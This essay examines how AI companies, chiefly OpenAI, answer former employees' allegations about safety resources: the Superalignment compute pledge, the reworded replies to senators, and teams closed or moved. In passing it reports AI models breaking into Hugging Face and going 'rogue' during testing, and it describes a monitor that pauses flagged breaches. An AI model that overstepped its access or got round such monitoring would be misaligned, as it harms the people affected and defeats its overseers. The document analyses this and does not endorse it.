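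Mrinank Sharma's letter, posted on 9 February, hardly makes an allegation. In *Why I Left Anthropic* he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Those pressures might have included a shortage of time or staff, but he didn't say so. Futurism called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma did list achievements, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*). This suggests that Anthropic used at least some of his work.

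To contradict the former employee, Anthropic would have had to claim that its staff face none of the pressures he described, and that would not have been credible. A reader therefore couldn't infer anything about the company's safety resources from silence or a polite farewell.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was more definite. She announced her resignation in a New York Times essay two days after Sharma's letter and said she was leaving over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI had published rules for its ads, but Hitzig feared that commercial incentives would eventually override them.

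She came closest to the subject of resources when she warned, according to CNN, that the technology could manipulate people and that researchers lacked "the tools to understand, let alone prevent" it. That claim is about what researchers know how to do, and it would hold even if OpenAI spent heavily on the problem. Her main point was a prediction, which OpenAI can't refute by describing its present rules, because it could keep them all this year and break them later. To answer her, it would have to make the rules hard to change.

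Some departing employees make no allegations. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic that month to become OpenAI's head of Preparedness, and wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it", according to VKTR. He was describing how fast AI was advancing, but out of context the quote could be mistaken for a complaint about testing time.

### Whether OpenAI reused its wording

Fortune (2024) published a long article on OpenAI that October. It drew on interviews with current and former employees and included a section on rushed development. A spokesperson said that OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterizations, but did not say which. This is a blanket denial, so a reader can't mark any particular claim as denied.

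| Date | Allegation | OpenAI's reply | Could both be true? | Would it fit another allegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI companies keep staff from warning the public | It is proud of its track record | Yes | Almost any |
| July 2024 | OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests | Held: it "didn't cut corners" | Yes, except for "failed at the process" | Any hurried launch |
| July 2024 | OpenAI treated the GPT-4o tests as an afterthought | Preparedness representative: the team prepared for weeks, and one week was enough | No | No |
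| October 2024 | Many claims about OpenAI's turbulent year | It disagrees with many characterizations | Impossible to tell | Any critical article |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's culture lacks care | It pauses training or holds back models when it needs to | Yes | Any complaint about speed |

OpenAI did not repeat the sentence about its track record in any later reply, but it did reuse some of its wording. In July 2024 it said it did "recognize" that a launch had been stressful, and in October it said it did "recognize that evolving from an unknown research lab into a global company" takes growth and adaptation. Both times the company acknowledged a strain that comes with success but did not say whether its managers were to blame.

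Verbs like "keep" and "continue" are also common. Altman and Brockman promised in May 2024 to "keep elevating" safety work, and Held said in June that OpenAI would "continue to engage". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, October 2026) reported that the company "keeps strengthening" its safety and security practices. These verbs are compatible with almost any allegation about resources, because a company can keep strengthening practices that are still far too weak.

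If a company has used the same phrases for years, that suggests nobody chose them with a particular allegation in mind. The repetition is not evidence of guilt, because a company that treated its safety teams well might do the same.

### Innocent reasons for a vague reply

Reporters rarely print a whole statement. The News International's line about Robinson would fit any allegation, so a reader who saw only that would take OpenAI's reply for a stock statement. Reuters printed a full sentence from the spokesperson. Bloomberg got more. In Constantin's summary, OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These measures relate to one of Robinson's examples, the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

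Much the same happened to Held's statement on GPT-4o. Futurism quoted two fragments of it, about stress and cutting corners, and called the language "specious". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* included Held's claim that OpenAI had held back multimedia features, which was the easiest part of the statement to check. It is only fair to look up a reply in two or three outlets and use the fullest version before applying either test.

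The Atlantic published Robinson's essay on a Saturday, and Reuters and Constantin both published stories the same day. Few companies could gather and approve figures on years of launches that quickly. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse if the company has still said nothing more definite a month later.

A company may also have given a more careful answer than the blanket denial that appears in an article. Before publication, it may send the reporter a list of corrections, and the reporter may fix some errors and summarise the remaining objections in a sentence. Readers cannot tell whether that happened with Fortune's article.

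Finally, critics who make vaguer complaints get vaguer answers. The swap test also works on allegations, and employees at many organisations could have written Sharma's sentence about pressures. Robinson's charge that OpenAI's culture is broken is more specific, but it still contains nothing that a spokesperson could correct with a number. The Post's sources talked about one model, one week and one party, and theirs was the story in which someone from OpenAI answered with dates, costs and names.

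## Check whether the reply answers a different claim

A firm denial is of little use if it denies something the employee never alleged. The best-documented example involves OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of its compute to controlling AI smarter than people. This case is hard to judge because OpenAI, its critics and the press have all reworded the pledge since 2023.

### Four details to compare

A claim about safety resources usually has a subject (compute, staff, testing time or authority), a quantity, a period and a recipient. A reply that answers a different claim changes at least one of these. Suppose the invented researcher writes that her team received a tenth of its promised compute in its first year. The company could truthfully give any of the answers below, and she could still be right.

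| Detail | Her allegation | A reply that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compute | "We doubled the size of her team." |
| Quantity | A tenth of what the company promised | "Her team's compute grew every quarter." |
| Period | The team's first year | "We will have delivered all of it by 2030." |
| Recipient | Her team | "Our safety researchers got everything we promised." |

Percentages need extra care. A fifth of the compute a company had on a particular day is a fixed amount, while a fifth of whatever it has at any time grows as the company buys more chips. Journalists have reported OpenAI's pledge both ways.

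A company that changes a detail may be correcting an employee who remembered the promise wrongly, rather than evading her claim. Readers can check by comparing both accounts with the original promise.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced the Superalignment team, which they would lead, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). They stated the compute pledge twice. In the opening paragraph they wrote that OpenAI was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", this time to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", meaning getting AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend.

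The quantity is a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although the company didn't say how many chips that was. The four-year period ends in July 2027. Sutskever and Leike didn't explain how OpenAI would spread the compute over those years, so one of Kahn's sources could think of three interpretations.

It is less clear who was to receive the compute. "This effort" could mean the new team or the wider attempt to solve the problem. The second version of the pledge supports the wider meaning, as does the next sentence, where the authors called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". The team was evidently going to get a lot of the compute, but OpenAI did not promise it the full amount.

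Sutskever and Leike also distinguished the new team's work from other safety work, writing that it was "in addition to existing work" on making models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. On the most natural reading, a researcher on another team who studied how to supervise superhuman AI would count towards the pledge, but someone who trained ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests would not.

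These distinctions disappeared almost at once. Leike himself left out "secured to date" when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips the company had yet to buy. Later that month, Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company would dedicate 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team, which is a much larger promise than OpenAI had made, and to a narrower recipient.

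### What people close to the team alleged

Kahn published his account on 21 May 2024, less than a week after Leike resigned. His half-dozen sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals of extra compute, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

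Five sources supported Leike's remark that his team had struggled for compute. They said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. This disagreement about timing makes it less likely that the sources had agreed on a story beforehand. They agreed on the main point, that the team never came close to its 20%.

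Their main point has a weakness, though, because the team lasted ten months and the pledge ran for four years. If OpenAI had meant to deliver 5% a year, the team would have received far less than 20% even if OpenAI had kept exactly to schedule.

The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1–2% of the company's compute fills part of this gap. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz got it from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, according to the passages of their article reprinted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). The figure is below even the 5% a year, but the two percentages may be shares of different totals. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, only slightly behind an even schedule.

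Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say that, it is more damaging than any of the percentages, because she would have had little reason to say it about a promise the company was on course to keep. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member whom OpenAI had fired, said in 2024 that the pledge was important for recruiting and that the company broke it. Both men had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, but they had also helped write the announcement, so they were well placed to know what it was intended to mean.

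OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not reply to Kahn. OpenAI did dispute one claim in the *New Yorker*, the researchers' belief that it was keeping its better chips for work that made money. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz record no objection from OpenAI to the 1–2% figure. A reader who saw only that OpenAI "disputes" the account could easily think it had denied the figure too.

### What OpenAI told five senators

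The closest thing to a public answer was a letter Jason Kwon sent on 31 July 2024, ten weeks after Kahn's article, to Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. The senators had sent Altman their questions nine days earlier and given him until 13 August to reply.

The senators had already altered the pledge. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate). They left out the July 2023 cut-off and the four-year period, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, although their footnote cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article. Kwon could have said yes to the question as worded, but he restated the pledge in his own words instead.

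| Detail | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" |
| Period | "over the next four years" | "over a multi-year period" |
| Recipient | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety", in any team |

Kwon kept the quantity the same, and he deserves some credit for that. By writing "had secured", he restored the cut-off that the senators had dropped, though a reader who didn't know the original pledge might miss the meaning of those words. His change to the period is more serious, because "multi-year" has no end date and the original pledge had one. The change of recipient matters most, because work on making ChatGPT safer, which Sutskever and Leike had listed separately, now seemed to count towards the 20%.

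Kwon then wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not only to one team. The senators hadn't asked about a team, so he was probably answering Kahn's sources. He denied that OpenAI had promised the compute to the Superalignment team, but he did not address the sources' claims about how little the team received or how often managers turned down its requests.

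OpenAI has a reasonable case on the point Kwon did deny. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so Kahn and Shapira both overstated the pledge by calling it a promise to one team. Kwon was right that other teams could share the compute, but the announcement doesn't support his suggestion that any safety work would count.

Perhaps nobody at OpenAI meant to mislead the senators. Their question was about AI safety, and Kwon may have just used their term. OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment team by then, so any compute it still owed would have to go to other people. But Kwon could have explained that the company had broadened the pledge after closing the team. By writing "always", he made a claim about what OpenAI had intended in 2023. Outsiders can't check that claim, and Murati's reported answer to Leike makes it harder to believe, because she could have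 told him if the pledge had always covered the whole company.

The senators had also asked OpenAI to describe the steps it had taken or would take to deliver the 20%. Kwon wrote three sentences about the pledge but didn't describe any steps.

Altman changed the wording again the next day. In a post on X that NDTV reprinted, he wrote that "as we said last july" OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety across the entire company. He left out both the cut-off and the period, and this was not what OpenAI had said the previous July. NDTV's summary of Kwon's letter also dropped the words "had secured". Within a day, readers had two new versions of the pledge, and in both OpenAI appeared to have promised a fifth of all its compute to safety work.

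### How both sides can be right

It matters who receives the compute. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them over four years. In the first year, it gives 2 units to the team it set up for the purpose and 6 to other safety work, such as training its chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

The team's leader resigns and says that the team got a tenth of what the company promised. She is right, because the team got 2 of the 20 promised units. The company replies that it delivered 8 of the 20 units in the first year alone. This is also right, because the company is counting 6 units that went elsewhere. An even schedule would be 5 units a year, so the company can truthfully add that it is ahead of schedule, even though the team got less than half of those 5 units.

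| What counts towards the promise | Units in the first year | Share of the 20 | Compared with 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team's compute | 2 | 10% | Behind |
| All safety work | 8 | 40% | Ahead |

They disagree about what the company promised. Neither has lied, and they agree on all the numbers, so more evidence about the chips would not settle the argument. A reader would have to go back to the wording of the promise.

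The company's earlier use of compute also matters. If it was already using 6 units a year on its chatbot, it would use 24 over the four years without changing anything. By its own count, it would have kept the promise with 4 units to spare, even if the new team had received no compute. It is therefore useful to ask a company that has widened a pledge how much of the compute it counts is new.

The example treats compute as something the company uses up, like fuel. But a company can use the same chips year after year, so someone could argue that it owed 20 units in each of the four years, for a total of 80. By that standard, even 8 units in the first year would fall well short. OpenAI has not said publicly which method it uses to count its 20%.

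### The Musk v. Altman trial

A trial might have settled the matter, since courts can make companies hand over internal records. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went before a jury in Oakland in April 2026. Sutskever and Brockman were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The trial does not seem to have produced evidence on the pledge. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026), which is relevant to how much the team deserved but not to how much it got. Musk had accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, so his lawyers did not need to show how the company had divided its chips. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also told them to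 stay away from broader questions, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

OpenAI's lawyers changed the subject when they questioned Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about safety teams the company had disbanded. She accepted that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). This was a fair point to make against Musk. But a company can treat safety better than xAI and still give its safety teams too few resources, so Campbell's concession doesn't rebut her other testimony.

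The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI could fairly cite the verdict in reply to someone who repeated those claims. The verdict would be a substituted claim in reply to someone who said the Superalignment team never got its compute, because the jury did not decide whether it had.

### The question about selling shares

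The letter to the senators contains a second substitution, which is easier to spot because nobody disputes what the senators asked. Their third question was about "tender offers", events at which a company lets investors buy employees' shares. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell them. A company that can exclude people from these events can punish critics without taking their shares, since a former employee could own shares worth a million dollars and be unable to sell any.

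The senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any provisions it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, such as "the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity", or to explain why it would not.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity, meaning shares the person had already earned. It added that it had told staff in May and July that it would not do so, whatever agreements they had signed. The senators had also asked about current and former employees' equity, but their question was about selling shares, not keeping them, so OpenAI's reply could be true even if the company barred its critics from every sale.

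OpenAI may never have planned to ban critics, since a ban would have caused a scandal and the company had just been through one over its exit agreements. Whoever drafted the answer may have seen cancellation and exclusion as one problem and believed the new policy dealt with both. The company may also have wanted to keep control over who could sell, since investors may not want to buy as many shares as employees want to offer. Even so, if former employees could take part on the same terms as everyone else, saying so would have been a short and reassuring answer.

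Kwon was more direct about the agreements themselves. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent agreements not to criticise it, and he said it would, except where the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

The answer about tender offers also affects how much outsiders learn about compute. Even after a company promises not to take people's shares away, those who still need its permission to sell have a reason to keep quiet or to withhold their names, as some of Kahn's sources did.

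### Why people miss a substituted answer

In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested how often listeners notice that a speaker has answered the wrong question. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version of the clip, but the moderator asked him about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others. Afterwards, the viewers chose from four options the question they thought he had been asked.

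Among viewers who had no special instructions, 88% remembered the question when the speaker answered it, but only 39% did when he answered the drugs question by talking about health care. Many of those who got it wrong thought the moderator had asked about health care, so the answer had replaced the question in their memory. A separate group read the answer without seeing the debate, and 94% of them could tell that it was about health care, so the answer itself wasn't confusing.

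Viewers' memory of the drugs question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. Rogers and Norton told some viewers to think about whether they liked the speakers, and only 25% of that group remembered the question, the rate expected from guessing. Among those told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered it.

| Experiment | What listeners did | Remembered the question when he answered it | Remembered it when he answered a similar one |
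|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watched without special instructions | 88% | 39% |
| 1 | Thought about whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| 2 | Listened to an audio version | 82% | 54% |
| 3 | Watched and then rated the speakers | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | Watched without the question on screen | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | Watched with the question on screen | 95% | 88% |

The second experiment, with 243 people, added a version in which the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker still talked about health care. In that version, 70% remembered the question. They also liked and trusted the speaker less when his answer was this far from the question, giving him an average of 2.75 out of 6, compared with 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked. When he dodged the drugs question, he averaged 3.28, which was not significantly different from 3.46.

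In the third experiment, with 275 people, viewers rated the speaker higher when he answered the wrong question smoothly (3.24) than when he answered the right one with many pauses and "um"s (2.78), which suggests why a speaker might dodge. A company's communications staff may face a similar choice between a polished reply to a similar claim and an awkward, incomplete reply to the allegation itself.

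In the fourth experiment, with 288 people, Rogers and Norton left the text of the question on the screen while the speaker answered. The share of viewers who remembered the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%.

These were spoken debates on American politics. Readers of a letter may do better than the viewers did because they can go back and check the question, but they often see the reply in a news story that only paraphrases the question, which makes checking harder. Rogers and Norton thought their figures, if anything, overstated how well people do, because people in ordinary life aren't given four options to choose from.

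They also warned that a vague summary of a question, such as "the economy", might help the person dodging it. "AI safety" is similarly vague. A reader who remembers the 2023 announcement as "the 20% safety pledge" will miss the change in Kwon's letter, since he also wrote about 20% and safety. The reader will notice it only if they have written down "superintelligence alignment" and "four years".

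Some legislators do check whether a reply answers their questions. In 2026, Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about its security incidents, and after the company replied, he sent a second letter listing what the reply had left out. On two of his questions about guardrails, he told the company, "Your response is silent on both." He gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer in full.

The relevant question about the pledge is how much of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 has gone to superintelligence alignment, on any team. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, after which the company can no longer say that the rest of the pledged compute is still to come.

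## Test the answer that safety work was moved rather than cut

Kwon told the senators that safety work went on all over OpenAI, so the compute for it did not have to go to one team. Similarly, companies that close or shrink a safety team often say the staff have moved and are doing the same work elsewhere. This can be true, but it is also a convenient answer for a company that has made a cut, because closing a team removes most of what outsiders could have used to check.

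### Why the answer can be true but hard to check

A separate safety team can be too far from the people who build the models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that colleagues may file such a team's warnings without acting on them, and that many security organisations have therefore moved their specialists in with the engineers.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made a similar argument in July 2026, when he put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A tester who first sees a model a week before launch can do little except report problems, while someone who joins the project at the start can influence how the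 company trains it.

Safety staff inside a product group may answer to a manager whose success depends on launching on time. This is less of a worry when the manager came from safety research, as Glaese did.

Outsiders can ask who leads a separate team, how many people are on it and what it has produced. Those questions are much harder to answer once its members move to other groups. Suppose a company closes a team of ten and moves everyone into product groups, where each person spends one day a week on their old subject. The company can truthfully say that all ten still work on safety, but together they spend only as much time on the subject as two full-time researchers would.

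The company may not know whether the safety work continues either. Few employers record how their researchers spend their time, so a spokesperson who says the work continues may be repeating what a manager sincerely believes.

### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team almost as soon as Sutskever and Leike left, as Lawfare noted. Leike had complained that the team was struggling for compute, and others said it never got the 20% OpenAI had pledged.

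Some of the team's work did move. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher who signed *A Right to Warn*, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the remaining members had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, so he had no reason to help its case, which makes his account more credible than a spokesperson's.

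Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, gave OpenAI's side two years later as a witness in the Musk trial. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he said other teams were doing some of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research. "Some" could mean most of that research or very little.

When a company says that a team's work has moved, it also matters whether the work that no current product needs has continued. Drawing on an interview Leike gave about six months before he resigned, Mowshowitz wrote that most safety work outside Superalignment had an easy business case, such as training chatbots to behave well. A product group has good reason to continue that work, but less reason to pay for research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet, which was Superalignment's subject.

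The people best placed to lead that research didn't stay long. John Schulman, whom OpenAI listed as head of alignment science that May, had left by August.

### Kokotajlo's count, August 2024

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He didn't think the others had coordinated their exits: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

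OpenAI could not have explained this drop by saying that the work had moved, because the 14 or so people no longer counted had left the company. But the count is only Kokotajlo's estimate, and he had left in April. Goldman described it as covering staff who "once focused" on long-term risks, and if it leaves out later hires, it could only go down. Kokotajlo also said that other employees were working on the safety of current models.

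OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared on 26 August. The next day Fortune added a spokesperson's statement that the company was proud of its track record, the same stock statement Held had issued about *A Right to Warn* in June. It contains no headcount or mention of anyone moving, so the best evidence for OpenAI in the article comes from its critic. The company could have answered Kokotajlo by saying how many people were working on AGI safety in January and in August, without naming them.

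Kolter said at the trial that about 200 people were working on safety. He included the people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse, most of whom Kokotajlo would not have counted in his figure of 16. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that Kokotajlo was badly wrong, or that OpenAI had since multiplied its safety staff by 12.

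### AGI Readiness, October 2024

When OpenAI closed Miles Brundage's team, the company's spokesperson commented only on his decision to leave, so outsiders could not learn from the comment what happened to the team's work.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified about its closure. Piedmont Exedra reported that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

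The team had been particularly worried about a few companies gaining control of most of the world's AI. It is hard to see which product group would take on that problem, especially since OpenAI might be one of those companies. A company can give everyone on a closed team a new job and still stop studying what they studied, so saying where the staff went doesn't show that their work continues.

Campbell's testimony describes one person's experience, and she may have missed an opening or wanted an unusual job. In the published account, she also learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close, months after it had closed. Still, she was under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine her, which isn't possible with the anonymous sources in most stories about closed teams.

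### Mission Alignment, February 2026

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, the employee who had criticised *A Right to Warn*. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had closed the team, transferred its seven employees and given Achiam the title of chief futurist.

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, but could not say where. It's understandable that the spokesperson didn't have this information ready when a reporter called. But only seven people were involved, so OpenAI could have found out where they had gone in an afternoon and released a list of their new teams without names. Without that list, outsiders could not check that the work was similar.

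The allegation in this case came largely from headlines, and it may be wrong about what kind of team OpenAI closed. Ropek's article quoted OpenAI's description of the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain quotes another version of the same article, which says the team's job was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer says the team promoted the mission, which is closer to the second version. If the second version is right, OpenAI lost little or no safety research by closing the team, and critics who list it beside Superalignment are overstating their case.

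### xAI and "everyone's job"

Reports about xAI in February 2026 went further, claiming that the company had almost no safety staff left. Most of them were based on one article in The Verge, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, in which a former employee said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Futurism's *Safety Last* and The Decoder both relied on it. The claim therefore appears in several places but rests on one report with two anonymous sources, which is too little to establish how many safety staff xAI had.

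Two other pieces of evidence involve named people. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety at xAI, announced that week that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2026), though his departure doesn't show that his staff left too. Devin Kim, the engineer who sued in June, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety before it fired him in September 2025, as Bloomberg reported. He still has to prove his case.

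Musk's answer is still worth examining because it does not depend on the anonymous sources being right. He replied that "everyone's job is safety" and, according to MEXC, cited Tesla and SpaceX as companies that make safe products without a large, independent safety department. He defended the absence of a department rather than denying it. On the four marks, his answer is "qualified" at best, and a reader could fairly call it "conceded".

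His argument has some merit, because engineers who think of safety as another department's problem are likely to build worse products, and a small team that everyone ignores may be worse than none. But the comparison with Tesla leaves out the regulators, who crash-test cars and publish the results, so buyers can judge a car's safety without knowing how the company is organised. Nobody tests chatbots for catastrophic risks in a comparable way, so outsiders need to know who inside the company is doing that testing.

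"Everyone's job" is also the hardest form of the answer to check, because there is no specific person, group or amount of time to ask about. One test is how the company treats an ordinary engineer who raises a safety problem. If safety was everyone's job at xAI, it was part of Kim's job, so a finding that xAI fired him for safety work would undermine Musk's reply more than any count of safety staff.

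### Four questions that separate a move from a cut

| Question | Suggests a move | Suggests a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Who now leads the work? | A named person has it as their main job | Nobody does, or several managers each have a piece |
| How many people spend most of their time on it? | About as many as before | Far fewer, or the company gives only a total for all safety staff |
| What has it published since? | New papers or test results on the same subject | Nothing for a year, or only work on current products |
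| Can it delay a release? | The people doing the work can do so, or can go straight to someone who will | They can only advise the managers who want to launch |

The most useful answer is the number of people now doing the safety work, and companies almost never give it. The count should include only people who spend most of their time on that work. Otherwise, ten researchers who each spend one day a week on it would count the same as ten who do it full time.

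Publications are easier to find but slower to appear. A paper that comes out two months after a team closes probably reports research done before the closure, so outsiders may have to wait a year for a fair test. Even then, an active group might publish nothing because of limits on what it can publish. Brundage left partly because of such limits.

The answer to the question about delays should be compared with the power the team had before the move. Superalignment was a research team, and if it never had the power to stop a launch, its members didn't lose that power when they moved. For a team that tests models before release, losing that power would be a serious cut even if every member kept their job.

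### The Preparedness team, summer 2026

The latest OpenAI case is the best test for the questions because the company has said more about it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to TNW, OpenAI called the change streamlining.

OpenAI then disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each responsible for one kind of risk, so OpenAI and the newspaper disagree mainly about whether that arrangement is still a team.

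**Who leads the work?** Jain leads it, and OpenAI deserves credit for naming her. But she is also responsible for the company's other safety work, and OpenAI didn't name the three leaders under her. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI, so he may be one of them. Nobody appears to have taken over his old job of looking at all the catastrophic risks together. Chen had told staff in July that OpenAI faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", which is a reason to keep someone in that job.

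Jain had become interim head of safety systems only in July, when Johannes Heidecke left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam also left that summer, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. One of Axios' sources said people saw the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Whether or not that was fair to the safety staff, OpenAI had lost several people who knew how it used to do safety work.

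OpenAI hasn't said how many people spend most of their time on Preparedness work. TNW wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job, which supports the company's answer. Kolter had named Preparedness as one of OpenAI's safety groups in May, but his figure of 200 covered all of the groups. Without the team's size before July, even an exact number now would be hard to interpret.

**What has the company published since?** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that Astra, the model whose launch the company later shelved, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made that judgement on 7 August, after the team's reported end, so somebody was still doing the team's central job, at least for cybersecurity. However, the post names no authors, and much of the testing may date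 from before the change. It also contains no comparable finding about biological or chemical risks.

**Can it delay a release?** Safety concerns did delay OpenAI's work that summer. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published the post. It also described a new rule for activity that its monitoring system flags as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

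That rule gives safety staff a definite power over a single training run or test. OpenAI did not say who decided on the longer pauses, so the pauses don't show that Jain or her staff could have insisted on them. Separately, the board's safety committee, made up of Kolter and three colleagues, can halt a release it judges unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). But the four directors depend on other people's tests to know when to do so.

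On this evidence, "moved" describes the cybersecurity work better than "cut". For biological and chemical risks, outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that someone is in charge. OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework. The new version could answer the first and last questions if it names who assesses each risk and who can stop a launch.

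## Weigh appeals to work that outsiders cannot see

When OpenAI said that someone was still in charge of biological and chemical risks, readers had to take its word for it. Companies often ask for this kind of trust when they answer former employees, by saying or implying that the critic worked on one team and doesn't know what else the company is doing. That is usually true, but the unseen work could still be minimal or unrelated to the allegation. Readers can't inspect that work themselves, but they can ask how much of it the company has let any outsider see.

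### Four grades of undisclosed evidence

Suppose the company in the invented example replies that the researcher's team was a small part of a much larger safety programme. It could back this up in four ways, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What the company offers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "We do a lot of safety work that we can't discuss." | Nothing |
| Named process | "Our safety board reviews every team's compute each quarter." | Whether the board exists, and perhaps who sits on it |
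| Redacted document | The board's minutes with the figures blacked out | What the board discussed and roughly how much is missing |
| Outside inspection | An auditor's report on the full minutes | The auditor's conclusions, methods and terms of access |

A dishonest company takes a bigger risk with each stronger grade of evidence it offers. It is unlikely to be caught if it only asserts that the work exists. If it names a board, a former member might reveal that the board never met. If it publishes doctored minutes, everyone who has read the originals will know. If an auditor checks its claims, the company would have to fool or silence the auditor.

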